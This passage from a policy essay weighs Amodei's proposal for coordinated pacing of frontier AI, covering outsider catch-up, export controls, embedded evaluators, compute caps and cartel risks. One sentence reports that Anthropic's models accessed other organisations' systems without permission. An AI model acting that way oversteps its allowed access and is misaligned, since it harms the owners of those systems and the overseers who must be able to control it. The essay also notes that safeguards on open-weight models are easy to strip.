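Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading American closed models by just over four months. Many developers of open-weight models are in China.

Suppose the leaders agree to halve their speed, while outsiders four months behind continue at the old speed. The table measures capability in months of progress at the old speed, starting from the leaders' position when the pact begins.

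| Months since the pact began | Leaders without a pact | Leaders with a pact | Outsiders | Delay in the most capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 months |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 months |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 months |
| 12 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 4 months |
| 24 | 24 | 12 | 20 | 4 months |

The delay never exceeds the outsiders' original lag, even if the outsiders do not speed up. They might speed up if the pact also sent them customers and investors, which would shorten the delay. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but the leaders cannot gain that much time on their own with a four-month lead.

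The result is different if outsiders progress mainly by copying the leaders, for example by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. When the leaders slow down, there is less to copy, so the outsiders slow down too. If the outsiders always stay behind, the most capable model after 24 months is 12 months behind where it would have been. The blogger thezvi leans towards this view of China in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially if China had to push the frontier forward itself.

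Amodei would also slow the outsiders directly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. These measures have the same function as the protection states once gave potash and citric acid cartels. If they halved the outsiders' speed too, the four-month gap would remain and the full delay would occur.

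Under the leakage rule, a cut by members reduces harm only if outsiders do not replace too much of it with something worse, so it matters whether outsiders are more dangerous. Customers can modify an open-weight model on their own machines, which makes any safeguards easier to remove, and its developer cannot recall it. The cut may also weaken protection. Amodei argues that well-built AI is among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. In the table, outsiders have the best models after the eighth month, so defenders would then have the weaker tools.

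Members may pose as much danger as outsiders. The July incident happened at OpenAI, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

### Whether anyone could see a breach

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators to address secret leads, which can undo a safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The evaluators would see training in progress, so a company would find it harder to hide a new AI model until release.

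Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has promised to admit them. But thezvi writes that the companies have not given evaluators full employee access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative alleges that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic, and reports that the company is paying the consultancy Accenture 1 billion dollars over five years to act as one. A contract of that size gives an evaluator a reason to please its client. Amodei cites banking as the precedent, but bank supervisors work for the government.

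Limits also differ in how easily an evaluator could check them. A limit on computing power is probably the easiest to check, since large data centres leave records of what they run. But training a model of a given capability takes less and less computing power, so a fixed cap would allow ever more capable models. By an estimate Goldstein and Salib cite, the parties would have to halve the cap every eight months to hold capability steady.

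A limit on using AI to improve AI targets the danger more directly but is harder to check. An engineer who asks a model to fix some code may be working on the next model or on the billing system. An evaluator could tell which only by reading the internal records that companies most want to protect.

### Who would collect the gains

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a reasonable condition for getting rivals to join, but it also means members could keep whatever they save by racing less.

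Suppose four developers each spend 20 billion dollars a year on research, half of it only to keep up with one another. If they agreed to drop that half and kept their customers, together they would save 40 billion dollars a year without raising prices. Their subscribers would get slower improvement for the same money, and bystanders would gain only if the slowdown made AI safer. A government could tax the savings or require the companies to spend some of them on safety.

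In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown among the leaders could help Anthropic keep its lead.

The table of outsiders complicates that suspicion. If nobody restrains the outsiders, a slowdown shrinks the leaders' advantage and then reverses it, so a company that wanted only profit would have little reason to propose one. With export controls and rules that bind everyone, a slowdown becomes much more attractive to the leaders. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the safety concerns are sincere. He also thinks the leading companies are vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

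Some of Amodei's other positions would cost Anthropic money. He opposes any weakening of existing liability, so a company that complied with the new rules could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. A cartel seeking only protection would be more likely to ask for immunity. Amodei would also leave states free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas.

### A private pact, a supervised pact and a binding rule

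Amodei's essays contain elements of three arrangements, which would perform differently.

| | Private pact | Pact under government supervision | Binding rule on all US developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace | Members | Members, with official approval | Congress or a regulator |
| Who stays outside | Any developer that declines | Any developer that declines | Foreign developers |
| Who checks | Evaluators whom members pay | Evaluators who report to officials | Inspectors with legal powers |
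| Who keeps the savings | Members | Members, unless officials attach conditions | Developers, unless the law taxes them |
| Antitrust risk | High | Low if Congress grants an exemption | Low |

A private pact can delay the frontier only by its members' lead over the most advanced developer that declines to join. If an American developer outside the pact is a month behind and keeps its speed, the delay is a month at most. A binding rule on all American developers would raise the limit to four months, the lag of foreign open-weight developers, unless export controls or an agreement with China extended that lag. In the essay that The American Conservative calls a plan for a cartel, Amodei writes that regulating "all US frontier AI companies" is the most effective method because it reaches those that will not cooperate.

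The waiver he requested falls between the first two columns. It would make talks lawful without requiring an official in the room, so the companies would still choose the pace and monitor one another. Officials could improve on this by approving only specific limits for a fixed period, publishing them, and forbidding any discussion of prices or customers. Government approval helped producers keep to their agreement under the steel code of the 1930s, but such help is useful only if the agreement is good.

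The main argument for a voluntary pact is speed. Amodei says laws take time, and he wants companies to set standards together while Congress deliberates. The accord came 17 days after his first essay. A pact could make sense as a stopgap, provided it did not reduce the pressure for a law. If the pact proved profitable, the companies would have more reason to lobby against a law.

A binding rule has the widest reach, but whoever writes it would have to decide what pace is safe, and nobody knows that. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose instead to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. They evidently believe that even the first such system would do more harm than good.

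None of the federal proposals for mandatory safety rules had become law by late November, according to a summary of Tam in *United States*. Several have bipartisan support, and they would require independent audits, incident reports, pre-release tests, or ways to shut down dangerous systems. California already makes large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. As Tam describes them, the state laws concern disclosure and oversight and do not limit how fast a developer may improve its models.

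The Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what the new Congress will do about AI, and that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. It suggests the states may move faster.
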